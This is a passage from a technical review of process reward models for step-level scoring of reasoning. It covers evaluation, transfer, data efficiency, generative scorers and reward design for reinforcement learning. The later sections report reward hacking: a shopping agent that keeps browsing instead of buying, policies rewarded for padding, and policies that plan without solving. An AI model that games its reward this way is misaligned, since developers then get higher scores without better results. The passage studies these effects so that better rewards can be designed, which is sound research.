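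### Why best-of-N can hide failure

Best-of-N, the usual test for PRMs before ProcessBench, ranks the four label sources very differently. The Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels came first and the human labels third, but only 1.6 points separated the best from the worst.

None of the three PRMs in the team's first trial beat majority voting on average. Voting among eight solutions averaged 66.2%, compared with 65.5% for the PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, 64.9% for the one trained on human labels and 64.4% for the one trained on soft Monte Carlo labels. Some PRMs beat voting on individual test sets by a few tenths of a point.

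Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it can penalise a PRM for detecting a faulty step. Suppose the two best candidates for a problem are a right answer reached through an invalid step and a wrong answer with a subtle error that the PRM fails to detect. A PRM that detects the invalid step picks the wrong answer and loses the point, while a more lenient PRM may pick the right answer and gain it.

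Solutions that reach the right answer despite an error are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, the annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of these cases, the one trained on human labels in 38.2%, and the team's released PRMs in 53.9% and 58.1%.

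A PRM can also do well at best-of-N by judging little more than the final answer. When a developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score, or by the product of their step scores, one very low score can determine a solution's rank. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these PRMs worked largely as outcome reward models (ORMs).

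Best-of-N accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model scores individual steps. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 68.9% in the best-of-8 test, and its PRM of the same size reached 69.3%. When both scored each step for ProcessBench, the ORM got 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs on PRMBench and in a best-of-8 test and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores (−0.05). But the best-of-8 scores were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, so close that chance could easily change their order. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that skill at finding errors is useless for choosing answers.

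Best-of-N is still the relevant test for a developer who only wants more right answers, provided it includes majority voting as a baseline. A developer who wants to locate errors or reward individual steps needs a step-level test as well.

### Other subjects

The best evidence that PRMs transfer between subjects comes from programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used each to choose among programs written by three policies. The table shows their results averaged over four programming tests.

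| Policy | One attempt | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did slightly better than the code PRM with all three policies. This may reflect the code PRM's labels as much as transfer. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and several models had to agree on where each error was. For code, Chen and colleagues had language models write the solutions and annotate them. They also measured only whether the chosen program worked, so the mathematics PRM may have picked good programs without being able to identify the wrong step in a bad one.

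Results in other subjects are less encouraging. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, weighted the votes of sampled solutions by PRM scores. On law questions, this raised accuracy over an ordinary vote by 7.9 points with their own PRM, trained on many subjects, but by only 1.3 points with Qwen's mathematics PRM.

*ContextPRM* (2025) ran a similar test on nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history, health and philosophy. Mathematics PRMs gained 0.5 points over majority voting, VersaPRM 2.2 and ContextPRM 6.5. ContextPRM used the same solutions as VersaPRM, but a judge model relabelled each step by whether it was sound and followed from the step before. ContextPRM also learned to score each step from only the question and the previous step, instead of the whole prefix.

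The new labels alone added 0.8 points over VersaPRM and the new input format alone added 1.1, but the two together added 4.3. In mathematics, the combination was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM, possibly because the new format hides the earlier steps. A PRM given only one previous step can't detect a contradiction with a value worked out five steps earlier.

The paper attributes the gains to learning a general logic of argument, and some of its results support this. Average accuracy across subjects rose by 3.6 points after training on psychology alone, 3.4 after philosophy alone and 1.2 after history alone. But some of the paper's examples are purely factual errors. One solution claims that the body needs the vitamin biotin to break down fatty acids, when the right answer is riboflavin. VersaPRM scored this step 0.98 and ContextPRM scored it 0.01. Logic alone can't reveal that error, so the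 new labels must also have taught the PRM to check facts more strictly.

Two other studies tested mathematics PRMs on other subjects, with mixed results. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) found that one PRM's scores correlated with correctness on graduate-level science and common-sense questions. The correlation shows that the scores contain some information, but not that they would beat a vote. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared ORMs with PRMs that had step labels only for mathematics. The PRMs did better on mathematics at every model size. Outside mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter PRM beat the ORM on code but not on science, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM beat it on science but not on code.

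All these studies judge PRMs by final answers. Pisano and Navigli's tests are more direct because they measure whether a PRM can identify the error itself. Before Pisano and Navigli added planning data, all four of their PRMs scored far lower on science, medicine and logic than on mathematics.

Code and mathematics consist largely of explicit steps that follow fixed rules, whereas many errors in law or medicine are false statements of fact, which a PRM can recognise only if its base model knows the subject. The size of the base model may therefore explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues used a base model with 72 billion parameters and ContextPRM used one with 8 billion. A developer moving a PRM to a new subject should label at least a small test set in that subject.

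The training method may also affect how well a PRM generalises. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests how well PRMs judge the actions of agents that use software tools. PRMs trained with reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar kinds of task than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating labelled examples), which tended to overfit to the kinds they had seen.

### Other policies

A PRM usually works best on solutions from the policy that supplied its training data. *PRM-BAS* (2025) tested this on problems with images by training separate PRMs on solutions from Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the policy, the PRM trained on that model's solutions did significantly better, even though the other PRM had learned from a newer model in the same family. The dependence is only partial, since a PRM trained on both sets improved four policies that had supplied none of the data.

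The gap in ability between the two policies also matters. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) used PRMs trained on a weaker model's solutions to choose among a stronger model's solutions. The PRMs still helped, but less. The paper attributes this to the PRMs having learned to give low scores to steps from which the weaker model would have failed. Monte Carlo labels have this weakness, but human labels shouldn't.

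A PRM can transfer to a policy from a different model family. *HumblePRM* (2026) used reward models built on a small Qwen model to train a Gemma policy to recognise when an image is too ambiguous to act on. The PRM raised the policy's score on ambiguous images from 59.0% to 63.6%, while an ORM lowered it to 55.4%. On clear images, the two gave nearly the same result.

Reasoning models that backtrack are a harder test because they break the rule that everything after the first error is wrong. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) notes that their reasoning often branches, repeats and corrects itself, unlike the tidy final responses that developers usually train PRMs on. It therefore scores the whole trajectory as well as each step. ProcessBench can't show whether a PRM scores such reasoning accurately, because none of the 12 models that wrote its solutions was a long-reasoning model.

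*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a flawed first step substantially worsened the later reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, even though these models can correct themselves. Using a reward model to keep only good first steps cut the compute needed to generate solutions by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. The paper also provides a test set of deliberately flawed first steps for measuring how well a policy recovers from them.

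A test for a PRM should record where each error occurs and whether the policy later corrects it. In the pencils problem from the first section, the weak policy writes 15 × 24 = 350 and then corrects it to 360. ProcessBench's rule would mark this solution as flawed at step 2. A developer choosing a final solution would rather have a PRM that gives step 2 a low score and step 3 a high score for correcting the error. Multiplying the step scores would still penalise the corrected solution, because the low score at step 2 would reduce the product.

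Chen and colleagues tested one policy that backtracks, QwQ-32B-Preview. The mathematics PRM beat majority voting by only 1.1 points with this policy, compared with 4.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter coder and 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The gain may be smaller because long reasoning is harder to score, but a strong policy also leaves less for a PRM to improve.

### Fewer training examples

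Most comparisons of training sets of different sizes also change the source of the solutions or labels, as the Qwen team's did. Learning curves that vary only the number of labelled solutions are rarer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide one for problems with images in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. They trained PRMs on random subsets of 565,096 solutions that had hard Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations per step, and scored them by F1 on the human-labelled steps of VisualProcessBench.

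| Solutions used | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| 28,000 (5%) | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| 56,000 (10%) | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| 141,000 (25%) | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| 283,000 (50%) | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| 565,000 (all) | 65.1 | 65.6 |

InternVL made 86% of its total gain with 5% of the data. Qwen made only 24% of its gain with 5%, but 93% with 25%. Each model saw its subset once, so training on the smallest subset took only 55 updates instead of 1,100, which may be why Qwen gained so little from it. When InternVL was trained for four passes on 25% of the data, to match the number of updates in the full run, it still fell moderately short of the full-data result and began to overfit.

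Li and colleagues explain the plateau with a standard bound from learning theory. For N labelled examples and T training updates, a PRM's error above the best achievable level is at most about

A/√N + B/√T,

where A and B are constants and noisier labels make B larger. With the number of updates fixed, using a quarter of the data doubles only the first term. If that term is already small, the loss hardly matters. The bound is only an upper limit, so it fits the results without proving the explanation. It does suggest that the plateau belongs to these noisy labels, and that better labels might keep helping for longer.

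Selecting solutions worked better than taking them at random. Only 7.7% of the solutions had both correct and incorrect steps according to their labels, and these taught the PRM the most. Li and colleagues ranked each solution by

[p(1 − p) + 0.05] × R,

where p is the share of steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of continuations from those steps. A solution with 60% of its steps labelled correct and R = 0.8 scores 0.23. If R is only 0.1, the score drops to 0.03, because many of the "correct" steps probably got their label from a lucky continuation. A solution with every step labelled correct and R = 0.9 scores 0.045.

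Trained on the top 10% of solutions by this measure, InternVL scored 65.5, slightly above its full-data result, while Qwen needed the top 25% to match its own. But the ranking requires Monte Carlo labels for every solution, so it reduces training time without reducing the heavy sampling needed to produce the labels.

In the same experiments, hard labels beat soft ones on the full, unfiltered dataset by 3.6 points with InternVL and 3.3 with Qwen. Earlier comparisons on unfiltered data had favoured soft labels or found little difference, so a developer should try both before training at scale.

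The results of She et al. suggest that a scorer that writes out its reasoning can learn from fewer examples. They had a larger language model write analyses of steps from PRM800K and kept those that agreed with the human labels. Their scorer reached 52.6 on ProcessBench when trained on 12,800 of these analyses, and 65.2 when trained on about 289,000. A PRM that outputs only scores reached 56.5 when trained on all of PRM800K. The written analyses contain information from the larger model as well as the human labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the human labels.

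Lightman and colleagues' learning curve kept rising up to 200 solutions per problem, but a large PRM supplied its labels instead of people. Neither that curve nor Li and colleagues' shows how much another 100,000 human labels would help after the first 100,000.

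## Scoring steps with little or no fine-tuning

Discriminative PRMs need many labels partly because developers usually replace the language-modelling head, which predicts the next token, with an untrained scoring layer. A generative scorer keeps the original head and outputs its judgement as text, so it may need far fewer labels.

A language model may have already learned to check reasoning in its earlier training. If so, fine-tuning only has to get the model to apply that skill to every step, finish the check, and state its verdict in a fixed format. Writing out the check should also help, because the model can redo a calculation before judging it.

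A scorer that keeps its language-modelling head can still output a number. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes the usual method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its verdict. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

### GenPRM

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained scorers on 23,000 solutions to problems from MATH. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step, then reads the program's output and gives a verdict. The team made the training data as follows:

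1. Sample up to 2,048 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and drop any problem without both right and wrong ones.
2. Sample 32 to 128 continuations from each step, with more for harder problems.
3. Divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it. Label the step correct if the result is at least 0.8.
4. Have QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write an analysis and a program for each step and judge it.
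5. Discard the whole solution if any of the sampling labels disagrees with the judge. This removed about 51%.

The rule in step 3 is stricter than an ordinary hard label. If a step cuts the success rate from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, even though some continuations still succeed. Using this rule instead of hard labels raised GenPRM's ProcessBench F1 from 73.2 to 75.2.

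| Scorer | Training solutions | Writes reasoning? | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 264,000 | no | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | over 1 million | no | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | over 1 million | no | 78.3 |
| 7B scorer trained on GenPRM's labels only | 23,000 | no | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-1.5B | 23,000 | yes | 57.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 23,000 | yes | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, average of eight checks | 23,000 | yes | 80.5 |
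| GenPRM-32B | 23,000 | yes | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | none | yes | 83.7 |

Zhao and colleagues list about 344,000 training solutions for the two released Qwen PRMs, but that figure is the size of the filtered set from the Qwen team's smaller experiment.

GenPRM scores higher than the Qwen PRM of the same size on harder problems, but lower on grade-school problems. The extended version of the paper, *GenPRM* (2025), reports 72.2 for GenPRM and 67.5 for the Qwen PRM on OlympiadBench, and 78.7 and 82.4 respectively on grade-school problems.

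GenPRM's small training set also took a lot of sampling to build. Before filtering, the team had about 47,000 solutions. At ten steps per solution and 64 continuations per step, labelling them took about 30 million continuations, compared with at least 240 million for the Qwen team's pool. GenPRM used about 65 times fewer training solutions than the 1.5 million the Qwen team kept, but only about eight times fewer continuations.

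The policy can also use a written analysis, unlike a bare score, to revise its solution. After three rounds of revision, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policies criticised their own work instead, accuracy reached only 46.1%.

### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues used even fewer labels in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). Their scorer, ThinkPRM, learned from 1,000 written checks containing about 8,100 step labels. The team had QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ-32B, check solutions from PRM800K four times each. They kept a check only if it was at most 4,096 tokens long and its verdict on every step was readable and matched the human label. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these checks took 1.5 hours on one GPU.

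The figure of 8,100 excludes labels used only to reject bad checks. When the team later applied the same process to all of PRM800K, about 98,000 solutions yielded 65,000 usable checks, roughly one in six of the checks sampled. At that rate, the first 1,000 checks would have needed about 1,500 labelled solutions, or 11,000 labels, which is still under 2% of PRM800K.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. Random guessing scores 33 to 39 on this F1, so it appears to cover only the verdict on the whole solution and can't be compared with GenPRM's. Though trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM also led by 8 points when choosing answers to 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points when choosing programs for 200 problems. Those leads amount to about seven questions and nine programs.

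Step labels still mattered for filtering. The team tried keeping every check whose final verdict matched the correctness of the answer, regardless of its verdicts on the earlier steps. This gave 128,000 checks, but they produced a clearly worse scorer than the 65,000 that matched the human step labels.

### Does fine-tuning only elicit the skill?

ThinkPRM's results before and after fine-tuning support the hypothesis. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 72.8 to 87.3 on OlympiadBench and from 67.8 to 85.7 on Omni-MATH. The share of unusable outputs, such as endless loops and missing verdicts, fell from 13.3% to 2.3% on OlympiadBench and from 18.6% to 2.3% on Omni-MATH. The gains in F1 are only slightly larger than these drops, so much of the improvement may come from learning to finish and give an answer. Fine-tuning also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's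 score on OlympiadBench from 5.0 to 76.3, and 1,000 examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics.

GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter scorer got 75.2 with written reasoning and 60.0 with the same labels but no reasoning. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis. With eight checks per step, a scorer trained only on the analyses reached 78.8, one trained only on the programs reached 69.6, and the full version reached 80.5.

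As with She and colleagues' scorer, some of GenPRM's skill may come from the larger model that wrote the analyses, QwQ-32B. With no fine-tuning, QwQ-32B did better than any version of GenPRM. For a developer who can afford to run a strong judge, the main reason to train a scorer like GenPRM is to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

The claim about the new head remains untested. Khalifa and colleagues trained their discriminative PRM to predict a plus or minus sign, so it appears to have kept its original head. The version of GenPRM without reasoning also kept its original head. A fair test would train the same base model on the same labels with each kind of head, without written reasoning in either case.

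Most of the base models had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so their checking skill may come from that training rather than from pretraining. Fine-tuning on all 65,000 checks improved ThinkPRM further on mathematics, but its performance on other subjects dropped somewhat. The first 1,000 examples may mostly draw out a skill the model already has, while later ones seem to teach it something specific to mathematics.

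### What the checks cost to run

ThinkPRM generates about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for each solution it checks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that generative reward models are about five times slower in relatively controlled comparisons, and far slower when they reason at length.

To compare total costs, suppose a check takes 3,000 tokens and a GPU costing $2 an hour generates 2,000 tokens a second. Each check then costs about $0.0008. Suppose also that a discriminative PRM reads 500-token solutions at 20,000 tokens a second, and that human labels cost $0.25 each, as in the earlier estimate for PRM800K. The table leaves out the small cost of training the scorers.

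| | Discriminative, 712,000 human labels | Discriminative, automatic labels | Generative, 8,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $178,000 | $750 | $2,000 |
| Scoring 1 million solutions | $14 | $14 | $830 |
| Scoring 100 million solutions | $1,400 | $1,400 | $83,000 |

The generative scorer is cheaper than buying 712,000 human labels until it has checked about 215 million solutions. A reinforcement-learning run with 1,000 updates of 1,000 rollouts each needs only 1 million scores. But a discriminative PRM trained on the automatic labels in the table, which Ding and colleagues produced with SCAN, is cheaper than the generative scorer from the start, though it finds errors less well than GenPRM. PRM800K's human labels are already public, so the saving on human labels matters mainly in subjects that have no such dataset.

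Generative scoring takes much more compute in guided search because every candidate step needs a new check. A beam search that keeps four prefixes, tries four next steps for each and runs for 20 steps requires 320 checks. Even at 1,000 tokens per check, that is 320,000 tokens for one problem, while the policy writes only 16,000 if each step is 50 tokens long.

Checking a long solution adds proportionally fewer tokens. ThinkPRM's training checks average about 130 tokens per labelled step, so a 200-step solution would need a check of about 26,000 tokens. This is slightly less than the 30,000 tokens the solution itself might take, but over three times the 8,192-token limit Khalifa and colleagues set for a check.

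The tokens GenPRM uses to check solutions could instead go towards generating more of them. On a set of school competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that with a small token budget, majority voting over more solutions worked better than having GenPRM check fewer. With a large budget, GenPRM gave bigger gains.

### DM-PRM: one yes-or-no question per step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, score steps without fine-tuning a scorer. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities rather than text. After each rollout, the model receives a log of the agent's actions and, for each step, a question about whether it made progress towards completing the task.

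The answers go into the training signal of an existing reinforcement-learning method, such as GRPO. GRPO is critic-free: it samples a group of rollouts for each task and compares each final reward with the group's average, so every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. DM-PRM adds a separate credit for each step:

credit = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where p is the probability that the step made progress, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps in the group. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.2, a step with p = 0.55 gets a credit of 2, and one with p = 0.05 gets −0.5.

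This is most useful when every rollout in a group fails, because GRPO then gets no training signal about the task. That happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the failed ALFWorld groups, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in only 21% of steps, but these steps made up 93% of the 10% with the highest credit.

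The table shows percentage success rates after training. GiGPO and GraphGPO are critic-free methods that already give credit to steps by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
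| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large and appeared in all three ALFWorld runs. On WebShop, its gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the usual variation between runs of those methods. Most of WebShop's test goals also appear in training. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0% in one run of each method.

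Scoring cost about $0.12 per training iteration of 128 rollouts and less than $20 for a whole ALFWorld run. Fan and colleagues also priced the use of a large language model as a judge on four sets of error-finding problems. The judge cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 problems, compared with $0.06 to $0.73 for the decision model. They compared the two on cost and speed but not on accuracy.

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved fewer than 8% of the tasks before training. In the first ALFWorld iteration, 38% of its steps were invalid or had no effect, and these are easy for a scorer to spot. A stronger policy would make fewer such mistakes, so the gain might be smaller.

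DM-PRM also gets more information than "no labels" suggests. The question for ALFWorld states what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched, and the log includes whether the episode succeeded. The scores don't simply repeat this outcome, which explains only 7% of their variance, while the kind of step explains 39%. But a user with a new problem has no outcome to supply, so these results don't show how well the method would choose among solutions.

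### RICL: comparing a policy before and after feedback

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the advantage of an action from how feedback changes the policy's choices. The method, RICL, takes a state from a finished episode and shows a second language model what happened from there on. That model writes advice for the state. The policy then reads the advice, and the method compares its action probabilities before and after:

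A(s, a) = β [log π′(a | s) − log π(a | s) + log Z(s)],

where π is the original policy, π′ is the same policy with the advice in its prompt, and β is a scaling constant. Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Suppose an agent stands in front of a key. It turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and picks up the key with probability 0.2. After it reads advice to take the key, these probabilities become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 1, the changes in log-probability are −0.92, −0.41 and 1.10. Advantages should average zero under the original policy, so we add log Z = 0.36 to each change and get advantage estimates of −0.56, −0.05 and 1.46. Training then makes the agent more likely to pick up the key even without the advice.

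The paper proves that, for any two policies, this formula gives the advantage under some reward function. But that function need not be the one for the actual task. For example, advice to walk away from the key would also produce valid advantages, for an agent whose goal is to avoid it. The accuracy of the estimate for the actual task therefore depends on the quality of the advice.

In a simple corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where the researchers could calculate the true advantages, RICL was as accurate with about 10 rollouts as Monte Carlo estimation was with about 1,000. They then used RICL to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on four BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows written instructions in a grid world. The policy reached about the same success rates as PPO with roughly a tenth as many actions in the environment. PPO trained a policy and a value critic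 of the same size, though from a different model family.

The trained policy also beat GPT-4o mini, which wrote the advice, so it did more than copy that model. When GPT-4o mini acted as the agent, it had a success rate of at most 40% on each of the four tasks. However, the policy's training combined RICL with a second stage that used the real rewards. Counting only actions in the environment also leaves out the calls to GPT-4o mini for advice on every state the agent visited.

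RICL can tolerate some bad advice. On one BabyAI task, the researchers replaced the adviser with a simple message telling the policy whether to keep or change its action. Training still worked when only 70% of these messages were right, where random messages would be right 50% of the time.

RICL's main limitation is that it needs a finite set of actions, because it calculates a probability for each one. A grid world has few actions, but a step in a mathematical solution could be almost any sentence. The paper suggests sampling actions instead of listing them all, but leaves this and any test on reasoning problems to future work.

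### Where these scorers fail

A language model used as a judge can flag a gap in an argument and still accept the argument. Khalifa and colleagues give an example in which a 14-billion-parameter model, not fine-tuned for judging, checks a geometry proof. The proof claims that two angles are equal "by symmetry" and then that both are 45 degrees. The model labels the symmetry argument "hand-wavy" and expresses doubt about the 45 degrees, but approves the proof because it judges the answer to be correct.

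Judges also depend on their own ability to solve the problem, a dependence that *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) lists among the main open problems for PRMs. GenPRM-1.5B and GenPRM-7B were trained on the same data, but their scores differ by 18 points. Repeated checks correct random slips but not mistakes that the scorer makes consistently. *GenPRM* reports that averaging eight checks raised GenPRM-1.5B's overall score from 57.3 to 63.4 but lowered its score on grade-school problems from 52.8 to 51.3.

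ThinkPRM still has other faults after fine-tuning. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they give little indication of how doubtful a step is. Once it has marked one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later ones wrong. This does little harm if a developer only needs to find the first error, but it could hide a policy's later correction.

The wording of the question put to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 69.0 on Omni-MATH when Khalifa and colleagues asked it to find the first wrong step, but 36.6 when they asked it to judge every step. Rewording the question used with DM-PRM lowered success in new ALFWorld rooms from 82.9% to 77.1%, measured partway through training with one run per wording.

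Even a sensible scoring question can teach an agent the wrong behaviour if the training method compares different kinds of steps. The untrained WebShop agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. When DM-PRM compared all steps together, the agent learned to keep browsing, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They also chose the WebShop question by testing four versions on scripted episodes in which they knew the right answer for each step, so a scorer that needs no labels for training may still need some for choosing the question.

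## Using step scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

The shopping agent that learned to browse instead of buying is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the results. Reward hacking is a bigger danger when a PRM trains a policy than when it ranks finished solutions. In best-of-8 selection, a PRM that overrates some kind of bad step does harm only if one of the eight solutions contains it. In reinforcement learning, each update makes highly scored steps more probable, so the policy produces more and more of the steps that the PRM overrates.

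Ranking many candidates has a milder form of this effect. Kim and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per question from an agent that searches documents. As the number of candidates rose, VersaPRM and the Qwen team's mathematics PRM chose worse answers and were more likely to select a plausible one that the documents didn't support. They often did worse than majority voting.

### Why the PRM needs fresh labels

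As the first section explained, a PRM can become less accurate when the policy changes, even though its old labels are still correct. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the policy, so a developer has to sample new rollouts, label their steps and retrain the PRM throughout the run.

Step labels must therefore be collected repeatedly. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling steps by sampling takes about ten times more rollouts for each step than sampling whole solutions alone.

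Suppose a run has 500 updates of 512 rollouts each, and the developer labels 1,000 new rollouts after every 50 updates. At $0.25 per human step label, the ten rounds of labelling cost $25,000 if each rollout has ten steps and $500,000 if each has 200. Monte Carlo labelling of the ten-step rollouts would take 800,000 continuations, by the earlier estimate. That is about three times the 256,000 rollouts in the run, and it would label only 4% of those rollouts.

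### How different rewards treat padding

Adding up step scores rewards the policy for padding its solutions. The table shows invented scores for four solutions to the pencils problem from the first section. The padding is six sentences that restate the question, and the PRM gives each one 0.95 because it is true. "Progress" is the total change in the probability of a right answer over the steps written, starting from 0.5.

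| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9) | 3.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Padding, then the same four steps | 9.2 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Padding, then a wrong answer (0.1) | 5.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Padding and no answer | 5.7 | 0.95 | 0 |

With summed scores, the padded wrong answer gets a higher reward than the short correct solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes PURE, which scores a solution by its weakest step instead. Padding then adds no reward, and one bad step lowers the reward for the whole solution. But the solution that restates the question and stops now scores highest, because it has no weak step. The logarithmic reward described in the first section has a similar problem, since each extra step can only lower the total and an empty solution scores highest.

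Setlur and colleagues reward each step for progress, measured as the change it makes in the chance of success, so a step that only restates the question earns nothing. They also keep the reward for the final answer, which a solution without an answer can't earn.

### Baselines and added rewards

A value critic's prediction and a PRM's score enter training in different ways. In policy-gradient training, the average update is

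E[Σt ∇ log π(yt | st) × (Gt − b(st))],

where st is the prefix before step t, Gt is the total reward from step t onwards, and b(st) is a baseline that depends only on the prefix. The term ∇ log π(yt | st) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make step yt more probable. The baseline drops out of the average because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1:

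Σy π(y | s) ∇ log π(y | s) = ∇ Σy π(y | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose a policy writes step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. For a parameter that raises the log-odds of A, the gradient term is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. A baseline b shifts the average update by 0.6 × 0.4 × b − 0.4 × 0.6 × b = 0. An extra reward of 0.5 for B alone shifts it by 0.4 × (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.12. The extra reward therefore pushes the policy towards B, even if B leads to fewer correct answers.

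An inaccurate baseline makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change the objective. Shan and colleagues argue that this makes value critics more resistant to reward hacking than PRMs. The objective is no longer exactly preserved if an algorithm also replaces some of the observed rewards with the critic's predictions, as PPO often does.

Some added rewards do not change the direction of the average update. A potential-based reward gives each step Φ(st+1) − Φ(st), where Φ is any score of a prefix (with a discount factor γ, it gives γΦ(st+1) − Φ(st)). From step t to the end, these rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(st). The second term acts as a baseline because it depends only on the prefix. If Φ is 0 for every finished solution, the added reward has no effect on the average update. If Φ(end) equals the final reward, it makes the average update larger without changing its direction.

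Summed PRM scores don't meet either condition. Two finished solutions with the same final answer can have different totals, for example because one has more steps.

### PURE: scoring by the weakest step

PURE multiplies each step's score r_i by a weight of exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T). At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The total future reward is then roughly that lowest score for each step up to and including the weakest, and about 0 for later steps.

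Cheng and colleagues give an example from training in which the policy wrote three planning steps and six solving steps to rotate a complex number. With summed scores, the planning steps had total future rewards of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solving step had a negative total. The update therefore made planning more probable and solving less probable, and policies trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. Under PURE, all nine steps became less probable, especially the first one with a negative score. The paper describes the low-scoring steps as incorrect, but the steps it prints are sound and the answer, 6 − 5i, is right. The PRM's low scores appear to be mistakes, and both kinds of reward would train the policy on them.

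For the main experiments, the team trained a PRM on PRM800K, froze it, and then trained the policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. For the runs in the last column, the PRM scored every solution, and an answer checker added a reward on a random tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer checker only | PRM plus some checking |
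|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

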